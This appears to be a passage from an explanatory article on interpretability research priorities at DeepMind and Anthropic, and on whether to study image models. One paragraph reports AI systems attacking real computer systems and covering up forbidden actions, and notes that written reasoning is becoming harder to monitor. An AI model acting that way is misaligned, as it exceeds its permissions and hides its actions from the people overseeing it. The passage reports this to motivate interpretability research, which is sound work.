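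Such choices will probably reduce some kinds of basic research. Nanda, Engels and colleagues hold projects on toy models and very small language models to a higher standard, because those models' peculiarities may not carry over to advanced systems. On the Alignment Forum, one commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected that asking researchers to justify their work by its likely impact steers them away from important discoveries, which often come from open-ended curiosity. Another replied that the vast majority of progress comes from incremental steps.

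Changing priorities can explain at most part of the field's slow progress. DeepMind spent much of 2024 on SAEs and changed course partly because the results were poor, so the change can't have caused those results. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda in 2025, reported that Nanda thought the field's most ambitious vision was probably dead because of technical and practical barriers. DeepMind's new priorities could still make complete explanations rarer from now on, but they did not end work on general tools. It released Gemma Scope 2 in the same month as the change.

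Anthropic described a similar change a year later. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that its interpretability team had long aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components. The team now gives more weight to research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, alongside new work on how models think and generalise.

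Lindsey's first reason is the need to understand misaligned behaviour in current models. Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what the models were "thinking" at the time. He is also concerned that written reasoning is becoming less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

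These reasons all concern what models can do and have done, not the difficulty of adapting tools to a new architecture. Anthropic can also study its own models for as long as it needs and plan its tools around them, so design changes may cause fewer problems for its researchers than for outsiders.

### Whether to branch out before the methods work on text

Researchers also disagree about how much effort to spend on images, sound and other kinds of data. Supporters of broader work argue that advanced models already handle several kinds of input, so researchers who study only language will miss part of what these models do. Others accept this work as a reasonable hedge but deny that it is urgent. They compare it to planning fusion power plants for many countries before anyone has built one that works, and argue that the field must first show that its methods can do something useful on at least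 one kind of model.

The fusion comparison assumes that language is the best place to develop the methods, which is not obvious. An image generator can be far smaller than a language model with comparably impressive abilities. Researchers can also more easily create realistic tests with a known right answer for image models. For example, a model trained to compress and restore pictures should return the original picture, whereas nobody knows exactly what probability a language model should give to each possible next word.

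Studying images may also correct a bias in research on language. People already have words for many concepts in text, so researchers tend to look for features that match those words. But a model may have useful concepts that no language has named. These are harder to overlook in images, where people recognise many patterns they can't easily describe. Methods for studying such concepts in images might then help with text.

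Cammarata's work gives some support to starting with models other than language models, since he revisited a small image classifier and then applied a similar approach to language models. But his conclusions are still disputed, and the choice also depends on which kind of progress researchers want to speed up. Studying image models will let them explain more of the systems people use, even if it teaches them nothing about text. If they want to find methods that work at all, they should study whichever models give the clearest tests, which for some questions will be image models.
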